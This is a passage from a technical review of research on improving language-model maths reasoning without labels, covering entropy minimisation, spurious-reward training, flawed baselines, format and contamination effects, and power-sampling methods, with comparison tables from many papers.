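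The gains from entropy training are too small to distinguish from chance. Sequence-level EM-RL solved six more AIME problems than the unadjusted model. Those six problems added 1.3 points to its average, which rose by less than that overall. All three trained versions solved 9 to 11 fewer Minerva problems than the unadjusted model. The gains from inference methods are larger, but they also come from single runs, and the settings may have been chosen on the test problems. The table is therefore stronger evidence that entropy training failed to help Llama than that inference methods are better.

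Labelled RLOO solved about 111 more problems than the unadjusted model, so Llama could improve with the same prompts and training program. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models have, which makes its confidence an unreliable reward. But EM-INF and adaptive temperature also rely on Llama's confidence, and they appeared to help. Luck may have inflated their gains, or the training settings that suited Qwen may not have suited Llama.

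The unadjusted Llama score on MATH-500 is also low, at 40.6%. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured 49.6%, and Kang and colleagues measured 50.6%. Even RLOO with labels reached only 52.0%, slightly above those untrained scores. Some of its gain, and some of the smaller gains in the table, may therefore have come from adapting to the prompt or answer format in this set-up.

### One prompt and ten steps

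Gao and colleagues used much less data than EM-FT, training on a single problem. At each step, they had the model write 64 answers to it and lowered the average token entropy of those answers. They trained for ten steps at a learning rate 20 times that of Agarwal and colleagues. The table averages results over four maths tests: MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023.

| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
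|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 31.3 | 56.0 | +24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 34.9 | 42.2 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.0 | 51.6 | +0.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (already trained with labelled reinforcement learning) | 50.6 | 44.7 | −5.9 |

Consistent with the other evidence, the gains were largest for the two Qwen base models, small for Llama, close to zero for the Qwen instruct model and negative for a model already trained with labelled rewards.

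These are also best cases, because Gao and colleagues report peak performance. Sixteen runs that differed only in random seed produced averages that varied by as much as a factor of two. Sampling the training answers at higher temperatures gave better results on average, but they still used a temperature of 0.5 for their main results because its wider spread included higher peaks. A developer without labelled test scores can't tell which run is best, so the typical result matters more.

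Choosing the problem also required labels, because Gao and colleagues had to check the model's answers to find problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes missed. In their example, the task is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The reference answer is 12.8 miles per hour, although the exact solution is about 12.7.

"One-shot Entropy Minimization" describes entropy minimisation as a way of shaping the model's output distribution rather than a way of learning, partly because scores peaked at around step 10 and then declined while the entropy loss kept falling. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on many prompts instead of one did not help either, raising its four-test average only to 45.4%.

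They also pooled the logits from sampled answers and measured their skewness, which is high when a few values lie far above the rest. Entropy training increased the skewness, and reinforcement learning with labels reduced it. Lowering the temperature would not change the skewness, because it divides every logit by the same number. The training therefore seems to have done more than lower the model's effective temperature. However, each model's logits came from its own answers, so part of the difference could reflect differences in the text.

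Gao and colleagues argue that the shift helps by giving the model more high-probability tokens to choose from. That is hard to reconcile with lower entropy, which means fewer effective choices.

Gao and colleagues' temperature results fit the idea of shaping better. After entropy training, scores fell steadily as the sampling temperature rose, and the researchers concluded that greedy decoding had become highly effective. Models trained with labelled rewards often did better at higher temperatures. Labelled reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation improved the model further, but the reverse order made it worse.

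If entropy training only shapes the distribution, it should rarely change which answer the model prefers. He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with the sequence-level entropy reward and tracking its greedy answer throughout. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

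But training also affected problems the model had not seen. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong. In every case, its greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. EM-INF cannot do this, since it never changes a greedy answer and carries nothing over between problems. Two test problems are too few to show how common such improvements are.

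A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses the possibility that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. It tests a new 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on strictly decontaminated data. About ten steps of entropy minimisation on one unlabelled example still substantially improved the model's performance in mathematics, logic and coding, so the effect does not require memorised test answers. The new model could still have gained from better formatting, as other base models do.

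### Larger gains on instruct models

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained only instruct models with their entropy reward, and their results conflict with the pattern of small gains on such models. To check for formatting effects, they also trained each model with a reward based only on whether it used the required answer format.

| Model and test | Before (%) | Format reward (%) | Entropy reward (%) |
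|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 22.1 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |

The format reward accounts for most of Llama's gain on MATH-500 but well under half of the gain in the other three rows. Entropy training can therefore improve an instruct model more than better formatting would explain.

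These gains are hard to compare with those of EM-FT or EM-INF, partly because the models were trained on the same questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues used separate training questions only for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where Llama gained only 0.2 points and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 0.5. But both models already scored above 85% on GSM8K, which left less room to improve.

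The fine-tuning study also sampled test answers at a temperature of 0.8, compared with 0.1 in the EM-INF experiments. Lowering the temperature of the original model may therefore have produced some of the same gain without fine-tuning.

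## How much of the fine-tuning gain comes from a low baseline?

Agarwal and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 43.8% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning and 67.2% after EM-FT. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3% before fine-tuning. If 64.3% is the right baseline, EM-FT added about 3 points instead of 23.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this argument about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the papers' reported starting scores with those from Qwen's developers and from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the reported starting scores were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one did in a proper test. They concluded that better test settings could produce the same gains without training. These settings include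 the answer format, answer parsing, sampling temperature, length limit and few-shot prompting (putting a few worked examples in the prompt).

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists Agarwal and colleagues' paper among the seven. The others are Prabhudesai and colleagues' paper on confidence, *Spurious Rewards*, which is about random rewards, and four papers that trained models using one labelled example, self-certainty, the probability of a reference answer, or agreement among the model's own answers.

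The summary attributes Agarwal and colleagues' low starting score to a sampling temperature of 0.1, but the prompt is a more likely cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained model with and without a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. With greedy decoding, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without the template and 50.6% with it. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 68.5% and 48.8%. Lowering the temperature therefore raised the score slightly, while adding the template lowered it by about 20 points.

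| Test | Untrained, Agarwal and colleagues (%) | Untrained, template, Wu and colleagues (%) | Untrained, no template, Wu and colleagues (%) | After EM-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 72.2 | 67.2 |
| AMC | 31.3 | 37.3 | 53.0 | 51.8 |
| Minerva | 14.7 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 33.1 |

Without the template, the untrained model solved 25 more MATH-500 problems than the EM-FT model and one more on AMC. On Minerva, however, EM-FT solved about 50 more problems than the untrained model did in either laboratory. Stricter marking by Wu and colleagues may explain part of that gap, since they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct at most 27.1% on Minerva, while Agarwal and colleagues gave it 43.4%. But Agarwal and colleagues' own starting score was also 14.7%, so a low baseline is a less convincing explanation for the gain on Minerva.

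Agarwal and colleagues name the maths version of the model in their set-up but label the untrained model "Qwen2.5-7b" in their results. Confusing the two models would make little difference on MATH-500, where Wu and colleagues measured the general base model at 40.0% with the template and 67.6% without it.

These scores also help explain why training and inference methods gained such different amounts. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding added only 2 to 4 points to the maths model's score, so sampling noise was not its main problem. With the template in place, even its most probable tokens often led to a failed answer. EM-INF and adaptive temperature never change the top token, so they could not have fixed most of these failures, but a different prompt or training could have.

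### Would a better test also raise the trained model's score?

In the discussion of the critique, a reader objected that it compared trained and untrained scores from different test set-ups. A better set-up might add 15 points to both scores and leave the gain unchanged. Running the original and trained weights under the same conditions would test this.

The authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said they knew of no trained weights released with the papers. They narrowed their claim to the question of whether the training improves reasoning if changing the test settings can raise accuracy. The reader suggested a milder verdict, that the papers gave too little evidence to be confident in their conclusions. That verdict is fair for EM-FT's result on MATH-500.

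The reader also doubted the higher baseline, because Qwen's developers had reported that the model scored only 55.4% when given four worked examples. The authors replied that this figure was for the full MATH test. Two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had measured 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500.

The whole correction is unlikely to carry over to the trained model, though a smaller improvement is possible. Adding the missing 20 points to EM-FT's score would give about 88%, more than the 82% to 84% that Wu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

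Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a model before and after training, with and without worked examples in the prompt. This is close to the comparison needed here, although their training used correct answers as the reward.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Untrained, with examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
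| Trained, no examples | 76.0 | 61.4 |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

The examples helped the untrained model and hurt the trained one, which suggests that a better set-up doesn't raise both equally. When each model gets the prompt that suits it better, the training gain shrinks from 36.4 points to 1.2 on GSM8K, but only from 25.4 to 16.2 on MATH-500. The low baseline therefore accounts for nearly all of the GSM8K gain and about a third of the MATH-500 gain. It could account for more of the MATH-500 gain, because the examples lowered the trained model's score by 16 points on that test and may not have been the best prompt for the untrained model either.

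An equivalent test of EM-FT would need the trained weights and several prompts for each model. It should also check whether training mainly stopped the model from declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. The maths tests don't penalise wrong answers, so a model that always answers can score higher without reasoning any better.

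### How a base model loses marks on format

A base model can lose marks just by leaving out the required tag around its answer. In a GSM8K example from Du and colleagues, the base model reaches the correct answer, 7, but doesn't put it inside the tag, so the marking program counts it as wrong. After training, the model does nearly the same arithmetic and adds the tag.

A base model can also fail to stop. If it goes on to invent and solve another problem, a program that reads the last boxed answer will grade the wrong one. It may also reach the length limit before it finishes. In Qwen's maths base model, Du and colleagues found that training weakened internal features that were active on stray characters, leaked code and long runs of blank lines.

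Three measures separate formatting from reasoning. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if it is in the required wrapper, lenient accuracy counts a correct answer in any form, and the tag rate is the share of responses with a valid wrapper. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, again trained with correct answers as the reward.

| Version | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) | Tag rate (%) |
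|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After short training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Untrained, with added vectors | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by 3 points, well within the margin of error. For the last row, Du and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added fixed vectors to the model's internal state during generation. The vectors represented the features that training had strengthened most, mainly ones for line breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step. This matched the effect of the short training run.

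Training had a larger effect after another 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in that comparison, and 98% of responses had a valid wrapper. Strict accuracy rose by about 36 points in total. Roughly 11 of those points came from finding more correct answers, and the rest came from putting answers in a valid wrapper.

Fine-tuning usually has less lost accuracy to recover in an instruct model, because its developers have already trained it on conversations in a fixed template. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the template changed the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by 1.4 points, compared with 21.6 for the base model. This depends on the required format, though, since the 1.5-billion-weight instruct model rarely used the wrapper before training. The two kinds of model also differ in more than format. Du and colleagues found that lenient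 accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points on a maths base model and hardly at all on maths instruct models.

These experiments used labelled rewards, but Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of correct answers by format showed the same pattern for a confidence reward.

### Format-only and random rewards

If much of the gain comes from format, rewarding format alone should produce a large part of it. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding any response that contained a box, whether or not the answer was right. Rewarding correct answers raised MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points. The format reward raised it by 13.8 points, from about 49% to about 63%, which is almost exactly the score other researchers had measured without any training.

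Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, and random rewards added 21.4. The sizes of these gains are uncertain. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert had reported gains of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for random rewards, which reverses the order of those two rewards.

A random reward contains no information about which answers are better, so the weight updates it causes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping in their training algorithm, GRPO. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, typically to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, clipping on average moves the probability back towards its old value whenever it leaves that range.

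Wu and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability is 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the push back only works upwards. The same holds for any token above about 0.83. A token at 0.5 can cross both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such bias. Random rewards therefore make confident predictions more confident, which is an accidental form of entropy minimisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise found that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes entropy.

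Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and found that GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, whose gradient estimate is unbiased. EM-FT uses no reward and no clipping, so GRPO's clipping bias cannot explain its gain, although EM-FT is designed to push probabilities in the same direction.

Shao and colleagues suggest that sharpening helps Qwen by strengthening a useful tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. The maths model, which cannot run the code, included it in about 65% of answers before training on spurious rewards and in more than 90% afterwards, and accuracy rose along with that share. Models without this tendency gained little or nothing from random rewards.

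Raising entropy can also produce a large gain, which is hard to explain by sharpening. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an earlier result in which training only to increase entropy improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4 points on MATH-500. EM-FT, which lowers entropy, gained 23.4 points on the larger model. If opposite changes in entropy produce similar gains, the gains probably share some other cause, and better formatting is an obvious candidate. The two methods differ later in training, since Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually makes the model collapse.

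One of Agarwal and colleagues' results is harder to explain by format alone. They also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, which should have taught it how to present an answer, but its MATH-500 score rose only to 48.2%. Imitating these solutions may also have damaged the model's own reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out a large format effect.

### Had the models already seen the tests?

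The higher scores from a corrected baseline may partly reflect memorization of the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could complete the text word for word and whether the continuation contained the right answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, exact completions (%) |
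|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Qwen could complete many problems from the older contests but none from the two tests published after its release, which is strong evidence that MATH-500, AMC and AIME problems were in its training data. When given only part of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% correctly without the chat template and 20.2% with it. The untrained model's score of 72.2% without the template may therefore include many remembered answers, which makes it a fairer baseline for the training gain but a poor measure of reasoning.

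Lambert suggests a looser kind of contamination, in which the maths model's developers may have trained it on variants of well-known test questions. This would explain why the model stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in those questions. It would have learned to solve the types of problem in the tests without memorising each answer.

To remove the influence of memory, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. The answers often have many decimal places, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would almost never be positive. They used a graded reward instead:

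$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 scores about 0.90 and an answer of 110 scores 0.45.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced slight gains at most. Wu and colleagues attributed these gains to learning the format, and they faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had succeeded on MATH-500 mainly because the model retrieved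 memorised answers.

The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach multi-step arithmetic, but Wu and colleagues did not test entropy rewards on these problems. Unlike a random number, a model's confidence can carry some information about correctness. Long decimal calculations are also a narrow kind of reasoning, and writing Python code without running it may help less with them than with contest problems.

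Researchers disagree about how much contamination matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that its training problems aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That makes memorised training problems an unlikely cause of its results, but the test problems could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains to particular layers that, in its account, switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model's answers change from wrong to right during training, which assumes part of its conclusion. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting findings to differences in how well a model already suits the task.

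Memorised answers do not easily explain two of Agarwal and colleagues' results. EM-FT more than doubled the Minerva score, although Qwen could complete almost none of those problems from memory. Token-level EM-RL also improved the score on LiveCodeBench, which its developers regularly update with new problems. EM-FT scored slightly lower there than the original model, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is because the new problems differ too much from the pretraining data.

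The later one-shot entropy paper also reported gains for a model pretrained on decontaminated data, which is further evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. Strict and lenient scores before and after the ten training steps would show how much of that model's gains came from better formatting.

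## Does sharpening each token differ from sharpening whole answers?

Formatting and memorised test problems explain part of the gains from fine-tuning, but training may also lead a model to choose better solutions. EM-INF and adaptive temperature sharpen each token without taking into account what could follow it. Other methods that leave the weights unchanged sharpen the probabilities of whole answers, and they score much closer to trained models.

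### An example with seven answers

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A (probability 0.4) or token B (0.6). Only one answer begins with A, while six equally likely answers begin with B. The A answer therefore has probability 0.4, four times the 0.1 probability of each B answer.

Sampling at temperature 1/2 squares the probability of each token and rescales the results to add up to one. For the first token, the squares are 0.16 and 0.36, so the model picks A only 31% of the time, and the most likely answer becomes less likely than it was before sharpening. EM-INF would also move probability towards B.

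The power distribution sharpens complete answers instead. It raises the probability of each answer y to a power α above 1 and rescales once:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With α = 2, the A answer has a weight of 0.16 and the six B answers have 0.01 each, or 0.06 together, so the probability of A is 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. Stronger sharpening widens the difference.

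| Exponent α | Chance of A at temperature 1/α | Chance of A under the power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 73% |
| 4 | 16% | 98% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

The two methods differ in when they rescale. Temperature sampling rescales at every token, dividing by the sum of the powered probabilities at that step:

$$Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^\alpha$$

Under temperature sampling, a whole answer therefore has probability $p(y)^\alpha / \prod_t Z_t$. The sum $Z_t$ is 1 when one token has all the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. Dividing by a small $Z_t$ increases the weight of every answer that passes through that step. The power distribution instead divides $p(y)^\alpha$ by the same number for every answer. In the example, $Z_t$ at the second step is 1 after A and 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after B, so temperature sampling gives the B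 answers six times as much weight, relative to A, as the power distribution does.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two distributions differ in general. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper with the same title, showed that they can be almost completely disjoint even for two-token answers. They extend the example by making B more likely and splitting it over many more continuations.

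Favouring the most likely whole answer helps only if that answer tends to be right. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy problem in which a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. The model is right 71% of the time without sharpening, 74% with each token sharpened at temperature 1/4, and 86% with whole answers sharpened by the power distribution at α = 4.

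The opposite can also happen, because the power distribution weights each text by its own probability, not by the total probability of its conclusion. If the six B answers were six wordings of the correct solution, setting α to 2 would cut the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 27%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that sampling from the power distribution can also make self-consistency less accurate even when it raises the total probability of correct solutions.

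### Sampling by repeated revision

No program can sample exactly from the power distribution of a real language model, because the denominator adds up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximated it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that make random changes to a draft and accept or reject each one. They used α = 4 and the following procedure:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
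2. The program picks a random position in the draft, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. The program compares the new draft x′ with the old draft x and accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

4. After ten attempted revisions, the model adds another block and the process repeats, up to 3,072 tokens.

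Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current draft is x. The unknown denominator of the power distribution cancels out of the ratio. With enough revisions, the drafts would follow the power distribution exactly.

Because the model writes its proposals at temperature 1/α, the powered probabilities cancel too. Only the sums $Z_t$ remain, so the rule favours drafts with fewer uncertain steps. In the seven-answer example, the program always accepts a change from a B answer to the A answer, but accepts the reverse only one time in six. This raises the chance of A from 31% at temperature 1/2 to the required 73%.

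Karan and Du compared this sampler with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments. Here, GRPO training rewarded correct answers to MATH training problems. Their tests included HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives percentage scores.

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
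|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
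| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling raised the maths model's MATH-500 score by 25.2 points over sampling at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature produced 19.4 of those points, and sharpening whole answers added the other 5.8, or 29 problems. Those 5.8 points may overstate power sampling's advantage over simple methods, since Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% for the same model with greedy decoding and no chat template.

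The GRPO models were trained only on maths problems, so their HumanEval and GPQA scores show how well that training transfers to other tasks. Phi's HumanEval score fell from 21.3% to 13.4% after training, which accounts for part of power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on that benchmark.

Power sampling kept more variety in its answers than GRPO. Given several attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it solved more problems than GRPO, and with enough attempts it solved as many as the base model.

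Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens. Their formula is an approximation for long answers. Adding up the revisions for the four blocks of a 679-token answer gives about 13 times as many tokens.

### Cheaper samplers and better places to revise

Ji and colleagues found a way to avoid the revisions. They proved that the power distribution chooses each token v with a weight equal to its low-temperature weight times a look-ahead factor ζ:

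$$\pi_\alpha(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid y_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_{\text{futures}} p(\text{future} \mid y_{<t}, v)^\alpha$$

In the seven-answer example, ζ is 1 for A and 1/6 for B. The part of the entropy gradient that EM-INF omits would make a similar correction for later tokens.

To estimate the factor, the model writes eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8% on MATH-500 and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 74.8% and 2.5 minutes for MCMC. Self-consistency with 16 answers beat both, scoring 78.9%. On a DeepSeek maths model already trained with GRPO, the method raised the MATH-500 score by only one point, while a temperature of 1/4 lowered the score by eight.

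*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) has the model write many candidates in parallel and weights each one by how well it fits the power distribution. When the weights become too uneven, it drops candidates with low weights and copies those with high ones.

Zhou and colleagues kept the MCMC method but changed where it starts revising. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so rewriting from there changes only details. Switching from a proof by contradiction to one by induction requires going back to an early choice. Their program is therefore more likely to start where entropy has just risen, and it adjusts the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution the same.

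To check that such positions matter, they had another language model judge whether each cut in a sample fell at a real decision in the solution, without showing it which method had made the cut. On MATH-500, 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts did, compared with 5.6% of the random ones.

The table gives their average scores over eight runs on MATH-500 and 64 runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own version of Power-SMC for the comparison.

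| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2026 | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50.1 | 4.8 | 58.5 | 3.2 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 68.3 | 6.4 | 77.3 | 6.4 |
| MCMC, random cuts | 73.1 | 9.5 | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| Power-SMC | 78.9 | 11.8 | 79.3 | 10.1 |
| MCMC, entropy cuts | 79.0 | 13.1 | 80.2 | 10.3 |

On the maths model, entropy cuts beat random cuts by nearly six points on MATH-500, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference was less than a point and not statistically significant. Sharpening whole answers also gained less on that model, about three points over low temperature. On AIME, entropy cuts had no statistically significant lead over random cuts or low temperature.

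These repeated runs make the gains from whole-answer sharpening more certain than those reported for EM-INF. They also cast doubt on the speed advantage that Ji and colleagues found for the look-ahead method. In Zhou and colleagues' own implementation, that method was the slowest of the samplers and took nearly twice as long as MCMC.

In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues also used entropy to choose where to revise. They reported speed-ups of up to 12.6 times over MCMC and a MATH-500 score of 75.8% for the same maths model.

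Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, added a preference for answers where the model's intermediate layers stay uncertain for longer. Their method scored 76.7% on MATH-500 with the maths model, against 78.5% for GRPO. They write that they trained their own GRPO models for this comparison, but all nine GRPO scores that appear in both their results and those of Ji and colleagues match to the decimal, so the comparison may not be independent.

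### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these methods succeed by searching for text to which the model assigns high probability, not for the reason given. With a realistic amount of computation, they say, the samplers don't come close to the power distribution.

Their evidence is clearest for Power-SMC. It started with 64 equally weighted candidates, but within 64 tokens the weight was so concentrated that only about eight still counted. By the end, all 64 answers descended from six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 should have increased the likelihood of the final answers, but it hardly changed.

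If the samplers are only searching, a simpler search should work as well, and Talwar and colleagues tried two. Best-of-N samples several answers at temperature 1/4 and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The version with resampling generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them.

They also tested the target itself by fine-tuning models to match the power distribution, a method they call Power-RLOO. For a model with new weights θ, the training loss is the average over its own answers of

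$$\log \pi_\theta(y) - \alpha \log p(y)$$

where p is the original model. The loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues run the model at temperature 1/α throughout, so the new weights only have to supply the look-ahead factor. Each cell in the table gives the percentage scores on MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
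|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO (fine-tuned) | Training failed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

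On MATH-500, best-of-N with resampling came within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. On GPQA it did worse than Power-SMC each time, but plain best-of-N did slightly better. Each search reproduces most of Power-SMC's gain on only one of the two tests.

The fine-tuning results were noisy and varied by model and task. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning scored highest, beating low temperature by three points on MATH-500 and almost six on GPQA. On Phi, it trailed Power-SMC by three points on MATH-500 and made no difference on GPQA. Each result comes from one training seed, and six points on GPQA is only 12 questions. Talwar and colleagues conclude that a closer match to the power distribution helps only when the original model already suits the task.

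On the base model, training collapsed into very short answers, which follows from using the power distribution as the target. Suppose a model spreads almost all its probability evenly over $e^{150}$ answers of 500 tokens, which is 0.3 nats per token, and stops immediately one time in a million. Raising each answer's probability to the power α = 4 gives the long answers a combined weight of $e^{150} \times e^{-600} = e^{-450}$ and the empty answer a weight of about $e^{-55}$, so a sample from the power distribution would almost always be empty. Sampling each token at a temperature of 1/4 would instead make stopping at the first token even rarer.

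The same reasoning suggests that Karan and Du's sampler didn't reach its target distribution on a base model either. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. A sampler that had converged might well have produced the short answers and scored worse.

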